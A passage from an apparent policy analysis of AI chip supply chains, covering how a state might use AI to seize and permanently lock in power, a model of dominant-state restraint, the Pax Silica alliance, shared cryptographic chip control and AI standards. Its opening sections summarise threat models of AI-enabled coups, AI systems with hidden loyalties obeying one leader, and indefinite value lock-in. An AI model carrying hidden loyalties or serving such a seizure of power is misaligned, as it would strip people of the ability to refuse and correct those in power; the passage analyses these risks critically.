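5. It uses AI to keep that power indefinitely.

The United States and its allies are close to the first step. The second step is plausible against countries with no chip industry, but China has found ways around each round of controls and is building its own supply. The third step has not happened. The best Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months on average, though the gap could grow if AI starts to do most AI research.

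The fourth step depends on whom the group wants to control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part in a seizure of power. AI systems that replaced these people and obeyed one leader would remove that protection. The paper also raises concerns about AI systems with hidden loyalties and about a few people having exclusive access to the most capable models. Control of chips contributes most directly to exclusive access.

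*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed argument for the fifth step. Past regimes changed partly because their leaders died, their successors had other ideas and their officials disobeyed. AI systems as capable as people need not have these weaknesses. An institution could store an exact record of its goals in many places, correct errors by comparing the copies, and have AI systems carry the goals out. The paper concludes that such an institution could in principle last for millions of years or longer, provided no outside power was strong enough to overthrow it. *What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill, 2022) similarly warns that AI could make one set of values permanent before people have had time to improve it. MacAskill wants society to keep its options open and let many ways of living compete.

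These are arguments about what is possible, and they assume AI that does not exist yet. The fourth step is probably the weakest between great powers. China has nuclear weapons, a large industrial base and chokepoints of its own, and it would have months or years to react. Control of supply also erodes, so the leader would have to turn it into some other kind of power before rivals built their own factories. At home, the fourth step is easier because a government already commands the army and the police. The domestic danger may therefore be greater, even though most debate about chip controls concerns China.

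If the first step has happened and each of the other four has an even chance once the previous one has occurred, the chance of reaching the end is about 6 percent. Those odds are invented, but a risk of that size would deserve attention if the result were permanent.

### Why a dominant state might limit itself

Clayton and colleagues show that a dominant state can gain by promising restraint. Suppose a country earns 100 when it uses the dominant state's system and 60 when it relies on its own. Without such a promise, the dominant state can demand 40, which leaves the country with 60. But using the foreign system would also weaken the country's own alternative. If the alternative's value fell to 50, the dominant state could demand 50. The country therefore does better to stay out and keep its 60, and the dominant state gets nothing.

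If the dominant state can bind itself to take no more than 20 percent, the country joins and keeps 80 percent, and both are better off than before.

Without such a promise, each country protects itself separately. Every country that leaves a shared system makes it less useful to the rest, which gives them another reason to leave. In the simplest version of the model, every country ends up using only its own system, and all of them are poorer than they would be if no state could coerce the others. This complete break-up depends on that version's simple assumptions, and the general version predicts only a tendency towards it.

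The simple model describes payment systems, which improve as more people use them. Chip factories also benefit from scale, so the model should apply to them fairly well. But Clayton and colleagues assume that a dominant state can make a binding promise, which is the hardest part in practice. Their model also leaves out any benefit from stopping a dangerous AI project, so it cannot show how much power a government should keep for that purpose.

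### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it limits abuse | Effect on oversight of AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More suppliers | Buyers can go elsewhere | More factories to watch | Takes years and costs billions |
| Allied pooling | Partners can object to a cutoff | Easier among members | The leading state can still act alone |
| Binding limits | Law narrows the grounds for refusal | Little change | Hard to enforce against a great power |
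| Shared control | No state can decide alone | Strongest, if rivals take part | Nobody has a working design |
| Open standards | Buyers can inspect and replace parts | Easier to trust | Adds no factories |

New suppliers need not make oversight much harder. According to Clayton and colleagues, a fall in the controller's share from 95 to 85 percent would greatly reduce its power. One or two new suppliers in countries that accept inspections could take that share without scattering production around the world. But few countries can afford to become such a supplier. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, expects rising costs to force governments to choose between the advantages of global suppliers and domestic control.

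Pax Silica, the American-led program on AI supply chains, is the main attempt at pooling among allies. It held its first meeting in December 2025, and by June 2026 The National listed 21 participants, including the European Union. On November 15, 2026, ten countries signed a declaration that calls the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor". Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the declaration, reports plans for five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation.

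Members hope for better access to technology. When the United Arab Emirates joined, its minister Saeed Al Hajeri said the country would get technology that many others lack, "but in a very structured way", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Yet the November declaration has no rule for sharing chips in a shortage and does not limit what Washington may withhold. Singapore signed it four days before the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent there. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, did not sign. So far, Pax Silica does much more to coordinate protection against outsiders than to protect members from the United States.

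Binding limits would address that problem more directly. A law could list the permitted reasons for a cutoff, require notice and let a court review the decision. Such a law would help domestic companies most, because foreign governments would have to trust Congress not to change it. A treaty with inspections would be harder to abandon quietly. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other.

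Under shared control, chips might need cryptographic approval from several governments before a large training run. Requiring every government to approve each run would let any one of them stop everyone's work, and requiring all of them to agree before switching chips off would let any one protect a violator, including itself. A majority rule would avoid both problems but let a majority act against the rest. Ansari knows of no prototype and lists other open questions, such as what happens when a government does not reply.

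Open designs could make any of these arrangements easier to accept. If the design of the circuits that check a chip's location or license were public, buyers could inspect it for hidden functions, though they would still need to verify that the factory had followed it.

### Could standards unify AI development?

Some people hope that standards could gradually make AI development less competitive. Under this "standardization hypothesis", AI companies would first agree on formats that require them to give up little, such as MCP. Next they might agree to disclose how they route requests and use customers' data, and later to accept verified limits on computing power. Eventually, a neutral system might pass each user's request to any company's model. Each step would remove some of the advantages that companies compete for.

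Success with the early standards is poor evidence that companies would accept the later ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all support MCP because it makes their products more useful, and they still compete fiercely. They would have a reason to refuse a rule that exposed valuable data practices. Common formats could even speed up the race, because a developer has to improve its models faster when customers can leave easily.

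Another problem with a neutral system for routing requests is that it might carry mainly routine work, since each company could gain by keeping its best model for its own direct service. If governments forced everyone to use the system, its operator could read every request and refuse any user, which would make the system a stronger chokepoint than SWIFT.

Companies are more likely to accept a demanding standard if it gives them something in return. For example, a chipmaker might welcome location checks if the checks allowed it to sell to countries it otherwise couldn't.
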